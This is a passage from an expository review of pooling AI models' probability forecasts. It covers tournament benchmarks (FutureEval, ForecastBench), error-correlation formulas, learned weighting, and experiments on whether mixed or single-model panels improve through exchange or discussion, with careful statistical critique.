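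One can also learn how much to extremize from past results, without a separate extremizing step. Peng and colleagues learn a weight for each model's log-odds, and the weights don't have to add up to 1. With two models, weights of 1 each double the average log-odds, which matches a = 2 in the two-clue example. Weights of 0.3 each multiply the average by 0.6 instead, which moves the forecast toward 50 per cent.

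The organiser of an AI panel can record every document each model has read, which is rarely possible with human panels, and so estimate how much the models' information overlaps before they answer. That estimate will usually be too low, because the record leaves out what the models learned in training, much of which they share.

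## How well does independent aggregation work for AI forecasters?

Tournaments show how much an AI panel gains from pooling despite that overlap. By late 2026, the pooled forecasts of ten good AI forecasters that never saw each other's answers were about as accurate as those of ten professional human forecasters who did. Larger or badly chosen panels have done much worse, and one pool of fifteen models scored worse than answering 50 per cent to every question.

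### Where AI forecasters stand

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots, programs that search the news and use language models to forecast without human help. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The professionals answered 99 of them.

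Metaculus pools each team by the median on yes-or-no questions. When the answer is Yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts the average score into a forecast.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome where professionals gave 70% |
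|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Chance could easily explain the gap in either 2026 tournament. In spring the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

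The professionals had three days per question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing others' forecasts, and the later timing may have given them slightly fresher news. FutureEval therefore compares independent aggregation by machines with a form of deliberation by people. It doesn't show whether discussion improved the professionals' forecasts, because Metaculus reports scores only for their final forecasts.

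Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot individually in spring, but the two teams almost tied, so pooling must have helped the bots more. One possible reason is that the professionals had read each other's forecasts and already moved closer together, which left less individual error for the median to cancel. By summer, only four professionals outscored every bot.

The other main benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top one was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model read their reasoning before giving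 a final forecast, so it doesn't rely on a formula alone to combine them.

The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with the forecasts of 2026 models, but says this method grows less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The test of equal accuracy for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, so it did not detect a difference, but this doesn't establish that there is none.

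Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market price. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objects that top systems may be repackaging those prices instead of forecasting independently. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection matters for pooling because averaging systems that copy the same price adds no information. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it.

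Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further than the Institute, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these forecasters are specialised systems, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

### Ten bots do better than one, and 274 do worse than ten

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a crowd of models could match a crowd of ordinary people. It compared the median forecast of 12 models with the forecast of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. According to Douven's summary, the two were statistically indistinguishable, though 31 questions were enough to detect only a large difference. The study combined the models' forecasts using only the median, so it couldn't show how much the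 choice of formula or of models mattered.

FutureEval gives a better idea of how many forecasters to pool. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the professionals had not answered, then scored teams of the top two, top three and so on against the professionals on the 99 shared questions. This way, a bot couldn't earn a place on a team by getting lucky on those 99 questions.

In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. A team of four did best, but the differences among these teams were too small to rank them. Scores fell for teams larger than ten and levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. By the table above, that gap is equivalent to the difference between 70 and 62 per cent.

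Combining several bots helps less than combining several single answers would, because many bots already combine multiple forecasts. Metaculus's own bots each aggregate five forecasts from a model. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, also combines several runs. Another bot, nostreambot, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models and includes xAI's Grok because its errors correlate weakly with the others'.

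The bots also use similar models. The ten highest-scoring outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Their bots probably differ more in how they search for information than in how they reason about it.

Falling quality explains the rest. The formula for correlated errors assumed that all forecasters were equally good, but the fiftieth bot is worse than the fifth. For two forecasters with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, the Brier score of their mean is

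(B₁ + B₂ + 2r√(B₁B₂)) / 4,

where r is the correlation between their errors, here including any lean they share. Setting this equal to B₁ shows how much worse the second forecaster can be before averaging the two does more harm than good.

| Error correlation r | How much worse the second forecaster can be | Example, if the first scores 0.150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.255 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 0.184 |
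| 0.9 | 11% | 0.166 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.158 |

Even a poor forecaster is worth including if its errors are nearly unrelated to the others'. But when two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.95, and one is 6 per cent worse, their average is worse than the better forecaster alone. These numbers are only a guide to FutureEval, which uses a logarithmic score and a median. A median resists a few bad bots, but not a majority of mediocre ones.

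### When the average is worse than no forecast

Douven's experiment shows how badly simple pooling can perform. Fifteen models, ranging from small ones that run on a local computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities for questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. They answered from their training, without searching. Douven then scored the pooled forecasts on 94 questions that were resolved after every model's training data ended, 44 of them as Yes.

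The table includes the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score | Chance of ranking a Yes above a No |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Neural network trained on past questions | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Logistic regression trained on past questions | 0.241 | 0.633 |

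The median scored 0.343, and the log-odds mean was worse still. All three simple pools therefore did worse than always forecasting 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. The mean's forecasts were confident even though they did not distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't. When forecasts carry no information and half the events happen, the expected Brier score is 0.25 plus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 0.5. The mean's score of 0.313 therefore implies that its forecasts were typically about 25 points from 50 per cent, at values such as 25 or 75 per cent.

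This doesn't contradict the FutureEval results, because the bots there read the news. Averaging can't supply information that none of the models has.

Logistic regression uses past questions to learn a weight for each model, which can be negative. Douven trained it on 160 older questions, and the models may have remembered some of the answers. It scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the mean (lower is better). Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.250, so most of that improvement required no information from the models. The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its gain came from a minority of questions on which the mean was badly wrong.

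The ranking column is better evidence than the Brier score that the weights captured real information, because pulling every forecast towards 50 per cent improves an overconfident pool's Brier score without changing the order of its forecasts. The rise from 0.498 to 0.633 must therefore come from reweighting the models. With 94 questions, 0.633 is about two standard errors above guessing.

### What the learned weights rewarded

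Douven ranked the models by the size of their regression weights, ignoring the sign. The ranking had almost no correlation with individual accuracy (−0.075) and a moderate correlation with how different a model's errors were from the other models' errors (0.482).

Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, which means that a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast. This sounds perverse but can be correct. Suppose the weights on two forecasters must add up to 1. The best weight on the worse forecaster is negative whenever

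r > √(B₁/B₂).

If two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.9, the best weighted average gives the second a negative weight once its mean squared error is about 23 per cent higher than the first's. The second then makes much the same mistakes as the first, only larger, so subtracting a little of its forecast removes some of the error they share.

To find out what the neural network had learned, Douven also had a program search for short formulas that imitate it. The simplest useful one was

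pooled forecast = σ(Gemini Pro's forecast − Claude Haiku's forecast),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. If Gemini Pro answers 0.8 and Haiku 0.3, the difference is 0.5 and the pooled forecast is 0.62. If both answer 0.95, it is 0.50. The formula can never go below 0.27 or above 0.73, and it treats agreement between the two models as worth nothing. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, better than any simple average of all fifteen models.

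Douven reads this as evidence that pooling works by exploiting differences between the models' errors. Theory supports that reading, but these data support it only weakly. The rank correlation of 0.482 falls short of the roughly 0.52 needed to pass the usual test of significance with fifteen models. Douven also scored the short formula on 94 questions after using about half of them to find it. When fifteen models give similar forecasts, many sets of weights fit past questions about equally well, so a new batch of questions could produce quite different weights.

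### Can two weaker models match a stronger one?

Peng and colleagues had far more data, because they used forecasts that ForecastBench had already collected. They compared 70 forecasters, each from a different model family, in 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group they set aside the strongest model and tried every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. Their best method, learned linear pooling, takes a weighted sum of the models' probabilities. They fitted the weights on half the questions and scored the pairs on the other half.

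| Pooling method | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 11 of 16 | 315 of 1,121 (28%) |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 8 of 16 | 84 of 1,121 (7%) |
| Simple mean | 8 of 16 | 70 of 1,121 (6%) |
| Log-odds mean | 8 of 16 | 52 of 1,121 (5%) |

The count of 11 groups out of 16 shows that a successful pair usually existed, but not that anyone could have picked it beforehand. Peng and colleagues learned the weights on the training half, but they identified the strongest model, the eligible pairs and the winning pairs from scores on the test half, which is why they call the comparison retrospective. With about 70 pairs per group, some will do well by luck. A pair chosen at random would have matched the strongest model only 28 per cent of the time, even with learned weights.

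The single model also benefited from hindsight, because it was picked as the strongest on the test half. Its score there probably reflected luck as well as skill, which made it harder to beat. A fairer test would choose both the pair and the single model on the training half, then compare them on the test half.

The learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so part of their advantage could come from correcting overconfidence instead of combining information. A control experiment by Peng and colleagues indicated that recalibrating individual models could not generally explain the gains. But pooling beats the best model most easily when that model forecasts poorly. The gains were larger in finance, where even the strongest models scored between 0.210 and 0.247, close to the 0.25 of a coin flip, than in politics, where they scored between 0.075 and 0.111.

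Adding more models hardly helped. Some combination of three weaker models matched the strongest model in 12 groups, but the number fell back to 11 with four or five. As in FutureEval, most of the benefit came from the first few models.

A tournament on business ventures gives a less favourable result for pooling. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) gave language models summaries of 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model predicted which project in every pair would raise more, judging each pair in both orders, for 870 comparisons in all. Csaszar and colleagues ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won, then measured the correlation between each model's ranking and the money the projects eventually raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

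| Ranking by | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best of three human investors | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor combined | 0.67 |

Combining the two strong models raised the correlation by 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Every larger combination, including the top three models and all models together, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the single best model beats simple averaging and voting on this task.

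The tournament scored rankings instead of probabilities, and 30 projects are too few to distinguish models of similar quality. Each model's ranking also used 58 judgements per project, which had already averaged out much of its random error. The remaining error was mostly systematic, and combining models reduces it only if their systematic errors differ.

A more serious problem with advising people to use the best model is that nobody knew beforehand that it would be Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings in the two samples correlated at only about 0.54. Someone using the first sample to choose a model for the second could easily have picked one that had mostly been lucky.

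### How alike are the models' errors?

How much a panel can gain depends on r, which measures shared error. Two models can also give similar forecasts because both are right. Csaszar and colleagues report that the rankings of the GPT-5 models, apart from the smallest, correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97, but these correlations measure agreement rather than shared error.

We can estimate the shared error from these figures. If two rankings each correlate with the outcome at ρ and with each other at c, the correlation between their errors is

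r = (c + 1 − 2ρ) / (2 − 2ρ).

The GPT-5 models had an accuracy (ρ) of about 0.7, and their rankings agreed with each other at 0.80 to 0.97, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.67 to 0.95. At the upper end, adding a second GPT-5 model would remove only about 2 or 3 per cent of the error variance. If two models' rankings agreed only as much as their accuracy implied (0.49), their error correlation would be 0.15.

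In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If the models had guessed independently among three equally tempting wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time.

But that 60 per cent is not a correlation coefficient, so it can't be used as r in the pooling formula. It leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, which are the questions where pooling helps. Two models could have a figure of 60 per cent whether they rarely or nearly always fail together. The tests also had fixed right answers, while forecasters' errors are differences between probabilities and outcomes.

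Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Similarly, Jeddi and others, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that more accurate models made forecasts closer to the pooled forecasts of humans. If these patterns continue, choosing models from different companies will bring less independence as the models improve.

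### Different models or more copies of one?

The ten-copy experiment of Alur and colleagues, described earlier in connection with extremizing, shows how much extra copies of one model can add. The expected Brier score of the mean of n copies is

F + W/n,

where F is the score of the copies' long-run average and W is the average squared scatter of single copies around it. If the single copy was typical, the scores for one copy and for the mean of ten imply that W is 0.0047 and F is 0.1135.

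| Copies averaged | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.1182 | 0.1151 | 0.1140 | 0.1136 | 0.1135 |

Three copies provide two thirds of the possible gain from aggregation, and ten provide nine tenths. For these copies, r is 0.1135/0.1182, or 0.96, though much of that reflects the unpredictability of the events.

Now suppose the organiser averages one forecast from this model with one from a different, equally accurate model. By the formula for two forecasters, the pair beats any number of copies of the first model if the two models' errors correlate at less than 0.92. If the second model is 10 per cent worse, the correlation has to be below 0.83. The case for mixing models therefore depends on finding others that are nearly as accurate and whose errors are not too strongly correlated. A few dozen past questions are far too few to measure either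 property precisely.

The evidence mostly favours building panels from different models. Aitchison and colleagues found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated and that somewhat weaker but more distinctive models can contribute more. In Peng's data, where every pair came from different families, learned linear pooling did better than both members in 96 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for the simple mean. Mixing models also protects an organiser who doesn't know which one will turn out best. A panel of copies relies on one model, and the copies can agree even if that model was the wrong choice.

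## Do AI forecasters improve when they see each other's forecasts?

Different models in a mixed panel make different mistakes, so they may be able to correct each other's errors as well as average them out. In two studies that compared mixed panels' pooled forecasts before and after an exchange, the exchange improved the Brier score by slightly less than 0.01. Copies of a single model gained nothing from exchanging forecasts or talking.

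### One written exchange among three leading models

Schneider and Schramm gave 202 questions, including the one about jobless claims, to panels of three. Some panels had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and others had three copies of one of these models. Gemini also condensed people's Metaculus comments on each question into three notes. With shared notes, every member read all three, and with distributed notes, each member read a different one. For jobless claims, one note gave the latest counts, another covered layoffs and weak hiring, and the third listed the states where claims had risen or fallen most.

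The table gives the log loss of each panel's median forecast before and after its members read one another's forecasts and reasons.

| Panel | Before exchange | After exchange | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, shared notes | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed, distributed notes | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies, shared notes | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies, distributed notes | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

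A log loss of 0.501 is equivalent to always giving 60.6 per cent to what actually happened. The exchange raised that equivalent to 61.8 per cent for the mixed panels with shared notes.

The mixed panels gained about the same amount with either kind of notes, but only one of the gains is statistically significant. The gain with distributed notes is harder to tell from chance because the effect of the exchange varied twice as much from question to question.

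Even the significant result is marginal, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests and did not correct for multiple testing. If the exchange never had any effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises the significant one from 0.017 to 0.068. With Brier scores instead of log loss, the p-value is 0.014, or 0.056 after correction.

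The tournament also fixed the number of questions at 202. Schneider and Schramm calculated that this was enough to detect, four times out of five, a true gain of 0.023 with shared notes or 0.047 with distributed notes. Each observed gain was smaller than the corresponding threshold. Statistically significant results from a study this small tend to be inflated by luck, so the true gain may well be below 0.020.

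Mixing different models lowered log loss at least as much as letting the models see each other's forecasts. Before any exchange, the mixed panels had a lower log loss than the panels made up of copies of one model, by 0.024 with shared notes and 0.042 with distributed notes. Schneider and Schramm did not test these differences for statistical significance, but an organiser gets them without running a second round.

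The second round might also have helped simply by making the models think again, since the prompt told them to review their own reasoning. The panels of copies are a partial check on this, because they got the same prompt and second round but didn't improve.

Individual forecasts were not significantly better with all three notes than with none, which surprised Schneider and Schramm. They suspect that condensing the comments lost some of their nuance or made the models overconfident. Because the notes helped so little, the distributed condition couldn't show whether models benefit from telling each other facts.

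### Talking until the group agrees

Schneider and Schramm's models exchanged written arguments once and kept separate forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had models hold a conversation and agree on an answer, as people had done in the Buenos Aires experiment. The study used three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

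Each model first answered alone. One copy of each then joined a simulated chat room, where they sent one short message each per round, in random order. They couldn't see each other's first answers, so they could share information only through these messages. The chat ended when all three gave the same answer, or after ten rounds.

One of the four tasks was the 2026 football World Cup. The models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and the 32 knockout matches before each round began. For each event, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues collected 12 independent forecasts and the answers of four chat groups. They also recorded the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The models received only the teams' names, couldn't search the web, and had training data that ended at least eleven months before the tournament. Polymarket traders had access to the latest injuries and results.

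To score everyone on the same question, they used the probability that each source gave to the market's favourite. The favourite won 35 of the 44 events. The published probabilities for each event give these Brier scores:

| Forecast of the favourite's chances | All 44 events | 12 group winners | 32 knockout matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 independent forecasts | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
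| Average of four chat groups | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.181 |
| Polymarket | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.163 |

The chat groups' average was more accurate than the independent average on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). It did not differ significantly from the market (p = 0.26), though it closed only about two fifths of the gap between the independent forecasts and the market.

The paper also reports far smaller p-values, including one of 2 × 10⁻⁸¹ for the same comparison. These come from repeatedly drawing random subsets of the same forecasts, so they show that the averages are stable for these 44 events but give little evidence about whether discussion would help on others. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues note that generating more answers can make the p-value for any true difference as small as one likes, and they rest their claims on event-by-event comparisons. The effective sample is also a little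 smaller than 44, because France, England, Spain and Argentina were the favourites in 20 of the events, and a model's opinion of France, for example, counted six times.

The chats changed the forecasts only slightly, moving the average by one percentage point or less on 24 of the 44 events. The largest change was in the probability that Mexico would win its group, which rose from 47.0 to 51.8 per cent. About 70 per cent of the total gain came from the 12 questions about group winners. The chats raised the favourite's probability on all 12, and 11 of those favourites won.

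One possible reason is that the question changed form. Alone, each model had to divide 100 per cent among all the teams, but in the chat the group had to name one winner and give that team a probability. Having to name a winner may itself raise the probability given to the favourite, especially when there are four teams to choose from.

Favourites also did well in this tournament: the market's prices implied that about 30 would win, and 35 did. Anything that raised their probabilities would therefore have scored well. If the market's prices had been exactly right, the chats would have improved the expected Brier score by only 0.0008, about a tenth of the actual gain. The market may have underrated the favourites, so this doesn't prove that the gain was luck. But the chats barely moved the forecasts closer to the market's prices, which were better informed.

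Extremizing the independent average by √3, the factor Alur and colleagues used, lowers its Brier score from 0.184 to 0.169, which is better than the chat groups' 0.176. Extremizing the chat groups' average by the same factor lowers their score to 0.158, so on these events discussion improved accuracy even after extremizing. Both extremized scores benefit from favourites winning unusually often in this sample.

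### Seeing numbers or having a conversation

The study's other tasks don't involve forecasting, but one of them separates the effect of seeing numbers from the effect of talking. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues photographed a glass jar holding between 38 and 589 small plastic disks, with a one-euro coin beside it for scale. For each of 14 such pictures, 12 groups of three models estimated the number of disks.

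Groups of three models made estimates alone, after seeing each other's numbers, and by agreeing on an answer in conversation. Seeing the numbers improved on the models' first answers, and conversation improved on them more. In a paired comparison of each group's results after seeing the numbers and after conversation, the agreed answer had the smaller error (p = 0.0014).

The errors were large in every condition. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues measured squared error on a logarithmic scale, so its square root corresponds to a typical factor by which the answers were too high or too low.

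| Estimate of the number of disks | Mean squared log error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of a group's three first answers | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Answer the group agreed on | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model's private answer after the chat | 0.159 | 2.5 |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, where the conversation beat simple averaging. After the conversation, the models' private answers were at least as accurate as their agreed answers on all 14 pictures, much like the private second estimates people gave in Buenos Aires.

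These results come from 167 groups but only 14 pictures, so they are better evidence about this jar than about estimation in general. The models also saw the picture again at every stage and could check a suggestion against it, whereas forecasters can't check a suggestion against an event that hasn't happened yet.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found a similar benefit when the models judged whether a conference had accepted each of 100 machine-learning papers. Discussion also helped the models detect hidden sabotage in records of another AI system's work.

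### Copies have little to teach each other

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the jar experiment with groups of three copies of one model. The agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of the copies' first answers for any of the three models tested (p = 0.22, 0.61 and 0.76). A Bayesian analysis supported the absence of an effect, finding the data four to six times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Mixed groups did improve in a sample of the same size. On 20 of the conference papers, again only the mixed groups gained from discussion.

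One explanation is that copies share the same leanings. If all three overestimate the number of disks, none of them is likely to object.

Schneider and Schramm's results fit this, though less firmly. They tested the mixed panels and the copies separately, and a significant result for one but not the other doesn't establish that the two differ. Their published figures allow a rough direct test. With shared notes, the effect of the exchange on log loss differed by 0.040 between the mixed panels and the copies, about 2.5 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. With distributed notes, it differed by 0.030, only about 1.1 standard errors.

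Panels made up of copies of one model seemed to do worse mainly because of Gemini. The log loss of Gemini panels rose from 0.651 to 0.703 with shared notes and from 0.627 to 0.675 with distributed notes, while the log loss of GPT-5 and Claude panels changed by less than 0.02. None of these changes was significant. Each model's panels answered only a third of the questions, so Gemini may have had harder ones. The paper gives the number of single-model panels as 606 in one place and 202 in another, but its test results match 202.

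Xu and colleagues point out that Schneider and Schramm did not measure whether the mixed models' errors were more distinct. The mixed models may have improved for another reason, such as one model having better arguments than the rest.

Other experiments with a single model also found no clear benefit. In *FutureSim* (2026), a simulation that replays the news day by day, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 forecast the same events and could see only their running average. Their forecasts drifted towards that average, even though the scoring rewarded them for usefully differing from the crowd. They were about as accurate as copies run separately.

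*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tested five ways of organising Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions, without web search. In one, three copies answered separately and a formula averaged their forecasts. In others, they debated for two rounds, or revised until their forecasts were within five percentage points of each other. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the study could have missed a useful gain, because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an improvement of 0.02 in the score takes about 350 questions per arrangement.

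Giving copies of a model different jobs doesn't necessarily make them different enough. In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) gave four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro different roles in forecasting the last 56 World Cup matches. One copy studied statistics and another followed the news, and each gave the three final scores it considered most likely, with probabilities. A third copy criticised both sets of forecasts, and a fourth produced the final forecast.

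The two specialists shared at least two of their three predicted scores in 50 of the 56 matches. On a measure that gave partial credit for near misses (higher is better), the statistics specialist scored 1.009, the news specialist 1.066 and the final forecast 1.030. Averaging the specialists' forecasts would have scored 1.038, halfway between them, because the measure adds up probabilities multiplied by points. The critic and the final stage did no better than this average. The differences are tiny compared with the variation between matches. The measure also rewards putting too much probability on the best guess, so it can't show whether the final forecast was better calibrated.

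### When one member is better than the rest

In the World Cup forecasts, the average of the small Gemini model's independent forecasts was more accurate than the mixed groups' agreed answers (p = 0.0095) and about as accurate as the betting market. The same model also beat the mixed groups at counting disks.

Discussion can improve a group's forecast by moving it towards its best member's, yet still leave it well behind. Suppose one model forecasts 0.8 and two others forecast 0.5, for a mean of 0.6. If discussion makes them agree on 0.65 and the event happens, the group's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.12, but the best model alone would have scored 0.04.

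The chat gave the other models little reason to defer to Gemini. Unlike the teams in the Good Judgment Project, they had no record of one another's past accuracy, and each message was only about a dozen words long.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that this isn't a reason to drop the panel, because nobody could have known in advance which model to choose. Claude judged conference papers most accurately, while Gemini, the best at football, judged them least accurately. A mixed discussion did better than most of its members, and nobody had to pick the best model first.

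That point is fair for a new kind of question but weaker when the models have a track record. An organiser with a few hundred settled questions of the same kind can estimate how good each model is and weight their forecasts accordingly, without any discussion. The paper's comparisons use equal weights, so they don't show whether discussion would beat weighting by track record. A record from a different kind of question may not help, as Gemini's results show.

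### Results on the other side

In some experiments, a simple calculation did as well as an exchange of forecasts, or better. The earliest, the second study in Schoenegger and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, used GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. Each model forecast the 31 tournament questions from the first study, then received the human crowd's median forecast. The prompt told the models not to ignore the crowd or rely on it too much.

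Both models improved after seeing the human median forecast. GPT-4's Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But averaging the model's initial forecast with the human median scored 0.12, significantly better than either model's revised forecast. Averaging moves a forecast exactly halfway towards the crowd, so this fixed rule did better than letting the models decide how far to move.

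The difference is less certain than it looks, because the test counted three runs of each question as separate observations. The models also saw only numbers from people, without reasons, so the result is a warning about models updating on a number and doesn't show how they respond to an argument.

*Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), an undergraduate thesis, tested conversations between copies of six open models on 483 questions from Manifold. Twenty copies of a model held four rounds of short conversations in pairs. The thesis compared the results with a formula that pulls every forecast towards 50 per cent:

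corrected forecast = (1 − λ) × forecast + λ × 0.5.

Conversation helped some models. Qwen-7B's Brier score improved from 0.445 to 0.319, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 per cent. But after the best correction formula was applied, forecasts with and without conversation scored about the same, between 0.20 and 0.25. The thesis concludes that conversation only made the models less confident, which the formula could do without any conversation.

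That may be true of these models, but for some of them the test was unlikely to show anything else. The best λ for Qwen-7B was 0.97, which turns a forecast of 0.9 into 0.512. When a correction moves every forecast this close to 0.5, almost any two sets of forecasts will score about the same, even if one contains more information. The models also had no news to read and little knowledge to exchange. One row of the results looks wrong, too. Llama-3.1-8B's score goes from 0.282 to 0.275, an improvement of about 2.5 per cent, but the thesis lists it as 19.7 per cent.

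*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared discussion with choosing among answers. Five small models each answered 270 questions on facts, reasoning and specialist subjects. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best of the five answers. In the debate, a separate agent defended each answer, with rebuttals and closing statements, before GPT-4o chose a winner. GPT-4o then judged the results of all the methods. The baseline won 82.5 per cent of the time and the debate won 13.8 per cent, although the debate used about two and a half times as much text.

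This is much weaker evidence against discussion than it seems, because GPT-4o both picked the baseline's answers and marked them. That gave the baseline a large advantage whenever GPT-4o's judgments were consistent. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 68 per cent of the time. The five models also never revised their answers, so the debate tested how to choose between answers, not whether models learn from each other.

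The approach is also hard to apply to forecasting, because a judge choosing between forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 can rely only on the reasons behind them and each forecaster's record.

### How far the studies agree

The two studies of mixed panels used different models and questions, yet found gains of almost the same size.

| Panel | Events | Brier score before exchange | Brier score after exchange |
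|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, shared notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 202 | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Three leading models, distributed notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 202 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Three small models, chat until agreement (Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues) | 44 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| Copies of one model, shared notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 202 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Copies of one model, distributed notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 202 | 0.169 | 0.170 |

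The top two rows use the same 202 questions, so they don't count as separate confirmations. The third row is independent of them, but its result relies heavily on a dozen football questions. A mixed panel probably gains a little when its members see each other's forecasts, though a true gain of zero would not be very surprising.

The finding about copies has broader support, because it held for leading and small models, for forecasts and pictures, and for written arguments and chats. But most of those experiments were too small to rule out a gain of 0.01, and only the jar task gave clear evidence of no effect.

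The effect of model strength on this gain is less clear. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues deliberately used small models and call it an open question whether the effect survives in the best ones. Schneider and Schramm used leading models, but those of 2025. As models improve, their errors may become more alike, which would leave a mixed panel with less to correct, but they may also get better at telling good arguments from bad ones. No study has yet compared weak and strong panels using the same procedure and questions, which would show which effect is larger.

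In most of the panels of copies, the members had also read the same material, or nothing at all. Copies can give each other new information if each has read different documents, as in Li and colleagues' panels.

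## Does the exchange add information or only convergence?

An exchange can pass on new evidence, correct a mistake that one member made with evidence they all had, or move the forecasts closer together without doing either. The forecasts alone rarely show which of these happened, because the members usually agree more afterwards in all three cases.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that a bill will pass this year at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and after an exchange all three give 0.3. The one that started at 0.7 may have learned from another forecaster's article that the committee had cancelled its hearing. Another forecaster may have pointed out that it had misread a deadline in a document all three had. Or it may have lowered its forecast only because the other two were lower. In that last case, nobody has learned anything, and 0.3 deserves no more trust than 0.4, the average of the original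 forecasts.

### Debate as a martingale

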